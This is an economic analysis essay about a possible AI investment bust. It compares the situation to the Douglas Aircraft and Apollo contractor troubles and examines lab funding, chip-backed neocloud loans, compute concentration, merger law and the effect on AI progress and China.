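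Six companies were interested in buying Douglas. Four could not or would not find the money, and Signal Oil and Gas lacked the managers. That left McDonnell, which made fighter planes and had built NASA's earlier Mercury and Gemini capsules. McDonnell and Douglas completed their merger on 28 April 1967, according to the encyclopedia article *McDonnell Douglas*.

Douglas ran out of cash even though it had a full order book and had been offered a government guarantee. A data centre builder such as SB Energy, which has $430 billion of contracts but still needs $174 billion to deliver on them, could also run out of cash, even if demand for AI didn't fall.

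Few healthy aerospace companies merged in the lean years that followed. Bright attributes this mainly to founders, who still ran many of the companies and did not want to end what they had created. The Justice Department also disliked mergers. It approved the Rockwell deal only after Rockwell agreed to sell a business-jet line that competed with North American's, and it let McDonnell buy Douglas because the two hardly overlapped. Consolidation came much later. Boeing, which had built the first stage of the Saturn V, took over Rockwell's space business in 1996 and McDonnell Douglas in 1997, bringing the makers of all three stages into one company.

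Skilled workers were harder to bring back. *Protecting the space workforce*, an opinion article in The Space Review, argues that the industry lost a generation of engineers in the lay-offs of the 1970s, and that many of them would not risk returning when it needed them in the 1980s. Douglas's trouble rehiring suggests the effect is real.

If an AI company failed, someone else would probably use its chips, because AI chips have many possible users. Nobody else could use the rockets left over from Apollo. NASA ended Saturn V production on 1 August 1968 (Weitering, *On this day in space! Aug. 1, 1968*). It built 15 and flew 13, the last of which launched the Skylab space station in 1973. Museums took the rest, and the rockets on show in Houston and Florida combine stages meant for different missions (Howell, 2019, *Where Are NASA's Extra Saturn V Moon Rockets from the Apollo Era?*).

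### What each lab would live on

A lab can pay for its work with a parent company's profits, its own customers' money or the next funding round.

| Lab | Main support in a bust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's advertising and cloud profits | Alphabet could decide to spend less |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's advertising profits | It depends on Mark Zuckerberg's commitment |
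| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's satellite and launch income | SpaceX has borrowed heavily to buy chips |
| Anthropic | Customers, savings and the share sale | Its compute bill peaks before 2031 |
| OpenAI | Customers and new investment | It was losing more than it earned in early 2026 |
| Younger labs with few sales | The next funding round | They have little else |

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the weakest parent. SpaceX had revenue of about $18.7 billion in 2025, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in an October 2026 post that the company had raised $40 billion of debt for chips, as quoted in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026).

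OpenAI may have more time than its losses suggest. InterCapital reports that OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. If all the money had arrived in cash at once, it would cover operating losses of $7 billion a quarter for more than four years. But SoftBank was still paying in October, so at least part of the round probably came in instalments. OpenAI also planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026, to about $50 billion, so its losses have probably grown.

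Three companies, two of which sell OpenAI computing power or chips, provided 90 percent of that round. If those suppliers had to save cash, OpenAI would lose its largest investors just when it needed another round.

Anthropic could survive a two-year slump, and Alphabet and Meta could fund their labs through one. At least three labs would therefore probably still be training frontier models after a severe bust, even if OpenAI and SpaceXAI lost their independence or cut back sharply.

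### How labs have already disappeared

Several younger labs stopped competing to build the best models during the boom, usually without being bought outright or shutting down. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff, and paid a reported $650 million, mainly to license its models. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June. In August Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders.

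Larger companies also bought stakes in smaller ones to hire their leaders. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's new lab.

xAI is the clearest case of a frontier lab being taken over whole. It had been the only major independent lab that owned most of the chips it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought it in February 2026. By May SpaceX had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre, to Anthropic. That site has about half the computing power that xAI had at the end of 2025, so the takeover was soon followed by a large transfer of compute to a rival.

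In a contraction, deals like Microsoft's would be cheaper. Labs pay their researchers partly in shares, and if those shares became worthless, a rival could hire the researchers without paying the lab anything. Within weeks, a lab could lose the team that makes it valuable.

A lab with paying customers does not have to close, though. American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while it rejects contracts it cannot afford, and the suppliers can then claim damages alongside other creditors. OpenAI could in principle shed much of its compute commitments this way and keep selling ChatGPT, as airlines have shed aircraft leases and kept flying. Its suppliers know this, so they would probably renegotiate first.

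### What competition law would allow

American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. It makes an exception for a failing company, but only if the company could not reorganise in bankruptcy and has tried and failed to find a buyer that would harm competition less. A lab that could cut its debts in bankruptcy and keep operating would struggle to qualify.

Who bought a lab would matter a great deal, as it did for Douglas. If Google bought Anthropic, it would remove a direct rival. Amazon's own models appear to be less advanced, so it would remove less competition by buying a lab. However, Amazon rents compute to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and if it bought one of them, regulators would ask whether it would favour that lab over the other.

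Price would further limit the choice of buyers. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March. After a 70 percent fall it would still cost about $256 billion, and most of the few companies able to pay that would also face the most scrutiny from regulators.

A buyer might argue that the United States needs a strong lab to compete with China. The Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar argument in 1997, when it decided not to oppose Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas. Its majority wrote that Congress had given it no discretion to approve a harmful merger on the grounds that the merger might help American trade.

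Other parts of the government were less strict. According to the European Commission (1997), the Defense and Justice departments warned Brussels that blocking the merger could harm American defence interests. They also doubted that the Douglas airliner business could survive alone. An administration that wanted an AI merger could similarly lobby foreign regulators, or decline to sue to stop it.

Deals to hire staff and license technology are harder to regulate because the buyer does not acquire a company. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection was not a strong competitor. Regulators are therefore least likely to stop large companies from hiring the staff of weak labs, which would be the most common kind of deal in a bust.

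Anthropic would be particularly hard to buy against its will. According to InterCapital, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body whose right to choose directors grows over time until it can appoint a majority of the board.

### Who owns the chips and who rents them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest labs used at the end of 2025. It converts every chip into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a chip that went on sale in 2022.

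| Lab | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | 90% range | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Alphabet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

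The five labs together used about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, of which roughly 16 million were running. The five labs used a little under 40 percent of the world's working AI compute. The rest ran other companies' models, open models, and systems such as Instagram's recommendation system.

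Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. If either failed, Microsoft, Amazon and the other owners would keep the chips and look for new customers. If a neocloud failed, its chips could change owners as well as users.

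### When a neocloud defaults

CoreWeave set the pattern for chip loans in August 2023. Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* describes how lenders led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone lent $2.3 billion to a separate company that held CoreWeave's H100s and the customers' rental contracts. This arrangement kept the chips and the rent out of any CoreWeave bankruptcy.

Such loans usually require the borrower to repay everything by the end of the term. According to 9fin, a debt-market news service, lenders insisted on this because they did not know what the chips would be worth later.

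Lenders typically advance 70 to 80 percent of the chips' value, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026). Lenders also want the borrower's income to be at least 1.3 times its debt payments, so a borrower at that minimum could lose 23 percent of its income and still make the payments.

Resale prices are the weaker protection. In *Collateralized Chip Obligations (CCOs)*, lesbarclays roughly estimates that an H100 sells for $35,000 to $40,000 new and $20,000 to $25,000 in an orderly sale by a lender. Suppose a neocloud buys one for $37,500, borrows 75 percent of the price at 10 percent interest, and repays the loan in five equal yearly instalments.

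| Instalments paid | Still owed per chip | Lender's loss if the chip sells for $22,500 | Lender's loss if it sells for $11,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $28,100 | $5,600 | $16,900 |
| One | $23,500 | $1,000 | $12,300 |
| Two | $18,500 | none | $7,200 |
| Three | $12,900 | none | $1,600 |
| Four | $6,700 | none | none |

If only one neocloud fails, its lenders can lose money in the first year or so of a loan, but hardly any after that. If many fail together and the price of used chips halves, a lender could lose more than a third of what it is owed, even after two years of payments. Many of the loans are new, so a bust in the next year or two would come while lenders' potential losses are still large.

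Lenders can also keep the chips and rent them out. In June 2025 xAI borrowed $5 billion from lenders including the investment firm Apollo Global Management. The contract let them take over xAI's Colossus cluster and rent it to other companies until they had recovered their money. In *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, McNulty (2026) doubts that the lenders would want to run the cluster, because about 9 percent of such chips fail each year and their value depends on a team that knows how to keep them running. If that team has left, the lenders might have to accept a low price from a company that has such a team.

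The change might be less dramatic for customers. Experts interviewed for *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) expect a new owner to take over a failed provider's data centre and change the prices. A customer that only trains models there could move to another provider with some delay, but one that runs a live product and stores its data on site would find it much harder to leave. Greg Clark of GDT, an IT company, warned that spare capacity elsewhere was very difficult to find and suggested that companies plan in advance where they would go.

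### Rents and the life of a chip

Rental prices show whether lenders could rent out the chips they seized. They fell steeply at first. Feeley reports that the short-term price of renting an H100 dropped by about 57 percent between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. A neocloud that took out the five-year loan above when prices began to fall would still have owed two-thirds of it in October 2025, while its chips earned less than half as much unless long contracts protected its income.

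Rents then recovered, rising by about 30 percent in early 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic rushed to secure compute, according to Epoch AI. In mid-October an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed deals and was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

By the end of November, lenders had lost confidence in neoclouds, but customers still wanted their chips. CoreWeave's bonds had yielded more than 15 percent for over six weeks. Nvidia's B200 chip rented for $9.52 an hour, up 4.7 percent in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The price of the more powerful B300 fell 5.7 percent to $10.85, but the price of the older H100 rose.

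Owners and critics disagree about how long a chip keeps its value. The investor Michael Burry said that assigning chips long lives in company accounts is a common modern fraud. According to Weiss Ratings' *AI's Buildout Has a Collateral Problem*, Nvidia answered that customers have good reason to spread the cost over four to six years, and CoreWeave said that its older chips kept about 95 percent of their value. That is far above the 57 to 63 percent that lesbarclays gives for a lender's orderly sale. Weiss Ratings points out that lenders should care more about the sale price than about the value in the accounts.

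Chips might stay in use for longer in a bust than in a boom. An H100 uses about 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.4 including its share of the rest of the data centre. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 11 cents an hour, or 4 percent of October's rent. Staff and repairs cost more, but an owner could still profit from renting out old chips at a small fraction of today's price. In a boom, owners replace chips early because power is scarce and newer chips do more computing with it. If building stopped, power would be less scarce and the old chips could run until they broke.

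### Who would end up with the compute

The likely buyers of a failed neocloud depend on why it failed. If it could not refinance its loans while customers still wanted its chips, as seemed possible in late 2026, richer companies would compete for a working business. Feeley expects companies with good credit ratings and their own power supply to buy the others at a discount. He thinks most of the recoverable value lies in sites already connected to the grid. Musk expects many of the more than 200 neoclouds to fail or merge.

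Hyperscalers would be the obvious buyers of a failed neocloud's chips because they already rent from neoclouds. Lambda, for example, borrowed about $1 billion to buy chips that Microsoft will lease (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal*). If Lambda failed, Microsoft could buy chips that already ran its own work. If the five hyperscalers bought a third of the compute they did not own at the end of 2025, their share would rise from 71 to about 81 percent.

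Nvidia could also end up holding a lot of compute. It now promises some neoclouds that it will rent their chips at set prices for six years if they cannot find other customers. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, a neocloud charges $6.75 an hour in the first year and Nvidia guarantees $3.68, in return for 40 percent of anything above that. Rents there would have to fall by 45 percent before Nvidia had to step in. By October 2026 Nvidia had put more than $170 billion at risk to support neoclouds, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*.

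Universities and small companies would gain more if demand itself fell. Neoclouds now prefer five-year contracts with large customers, and the few that offer one-year rentals sometimes ask for full payment in advance. Companies that run open models for others mostly refuse to sign for more than a year, so they don't get the compute. In a glut, neoclouds would have to offer such customers short contracts at low prices.

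Cheaper chips would let universities run more experiments on small models. At $2.74 an hour, a research group with $1 million could rent 42 H100s for a year, and at half the price it could rent 83. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. Start-ups might gain less, because a crash that made chips cheap would also make it harder to raise the money to rent them.

Unfinished sites would be the hardest to sell. Suppliers could send undelivered chips to other customers, but a half-built data centre cannot be moved. A buyer would pay for one with a grid connection, and one without might stand empty. Some of the excess left by an AI bust would therefore be buildings without power, whereas the idle fibre left by the telecoms bust needed only new equipment at each end to be usable.

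### How far AI progress would slow

A lasting fall in spending would slow AI progress, though with a delay. In an exchange with a reader, Todd argued that past investment has already determined much of the growth in compute, so a cut might take a couple of years to have its full effect. By then, further advances might have attracted new investment. The reader became less worried that lower spending and slower progress would reinforce each other. Todd also noted that debt now pays for more of the compute than it once did, which makes it more likely that a fall in share prices would cut real investment.

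The table uses Epoch AI's estimates to illustrate how large the delay could be. Epoch estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, that hyperscalers raise spending by about 70 percent a year, and that a dollar buys about 30 percent more computing power each year. The table continues those trends through 2026 and then changes only the spending. It does not account for chips wearing out.

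| Spending after 2026 | Compute at end of 2027 (end of 2026 = 100) | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 70% a year | 232 | 523 | 1,166 |
| Stays level | 177 | 278 | 409 |
| Halves and stays there | 139 | 189 | 254 |

Even if spending halved, the world would have more compute every year, because companies would add new chips to those already running. But compute would grow more slowly. It would reach the level expected for the end of 2027 under continued growth about 20 months late, and the 2028 level about three and a half years late. Progress would slow more each year that spending stayed down, so a correction would do much less harm to AI than a collapse.

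Epoch AI expects some slowdown even without a bust. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute about fourfold a year, while the world's total has been tripling. At those rates, their share of the world's total would rise from about 20 percent to about 80 percent in five years, leaving them little room to grow faster than the industry. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop then, since companies can still improve their models with a fixed amount of compute.

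Having fewer labs could offset part of a fall in total compute. If five labs shared the frontier's chips equally and two failed, total compute could drop by 40 percent and each of the three survivors could still have as much as before. Progress at the frontier depends more on how much compute the leading labs have than on how many labs there are. But the survivors would have to pay for the extra chips, and the field would lose ideas that the failed labs might have tried.

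Labs could also devote a smaller share of their compute to research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and running models for customers in 2025. A lab that badly needed revenue might use three-quarters of its compute to serve customers, which would halve its research compute and, by Tadepalli's formula, slow its software progress by about 27 percent. A lab that had lost customers would have spare chips and could do more research for as long as it could pay for them.

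### China and open models

If American labs slowed down and Chinese labs did not, the gap between them would close quickly. A Chinese lab six months behind would catch up in about a year if American progress fell to half its former pace and Chinese progress continued unchanged. If American progress slowed by 27 percent instead, catching up would take nearly two years.

That assumes Chinese labs do not need to learn from American ones. Followers usually make progress more cheaply than leaders because they can study their rivals' products and published methods. If the leaders slowed down, the followers would soon have less to copy and would probably slow down too.

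Chatham House is more concerned with customers than with who has the best model. It expects that in a bust American companies would raise prices and concentrate on wealthy customers, leaving developing countries to cheaper Chinese models. Those models would be expensive to replace once a country had built them into its telephone networks and public services, and Chatham House warns of spying and hidden switches that could shut systems down.

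Cheap chips, however, would push American prices down. A company that rented compute on short contracts could lower its prices after a crash, while a lab tied to long contracts would still be paying boom-time rates. American companies that run open models for customers would therefore benefit most, and many of those models might be Chinese. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that demand for open models such as DeepSeek's might already be surging and their quality was not far behind.

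Developers of open models would still need money for training, because they give the models away. Meta and Alibaba can fund it from their other businesses, but a start-up with no such income would be as vulnerable to a contraction as any other young lab.

A glut could also help Chinese companies get compute. American rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, and most of the chips Epoch AI counts as Chinese-owned are Huawei's or weaker versions that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with those rules. But these companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad. A struggling neocloud with unused capacity would have a strong reason to accept them as customers, and lenders selling seized chips would care more about the price than about where the chips went.

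Chatham House thinks Washington might respond to a bust by tightening its export controls, but notes that smuggling weakens the controls and that they encourage China to develop its own chips. Controls on renting compute would be harder to enforce if hundreds of bankrupt sites changed hands at once, but easier if a few hyperscalers bought the sites, since the government would have fewer owners to watch.
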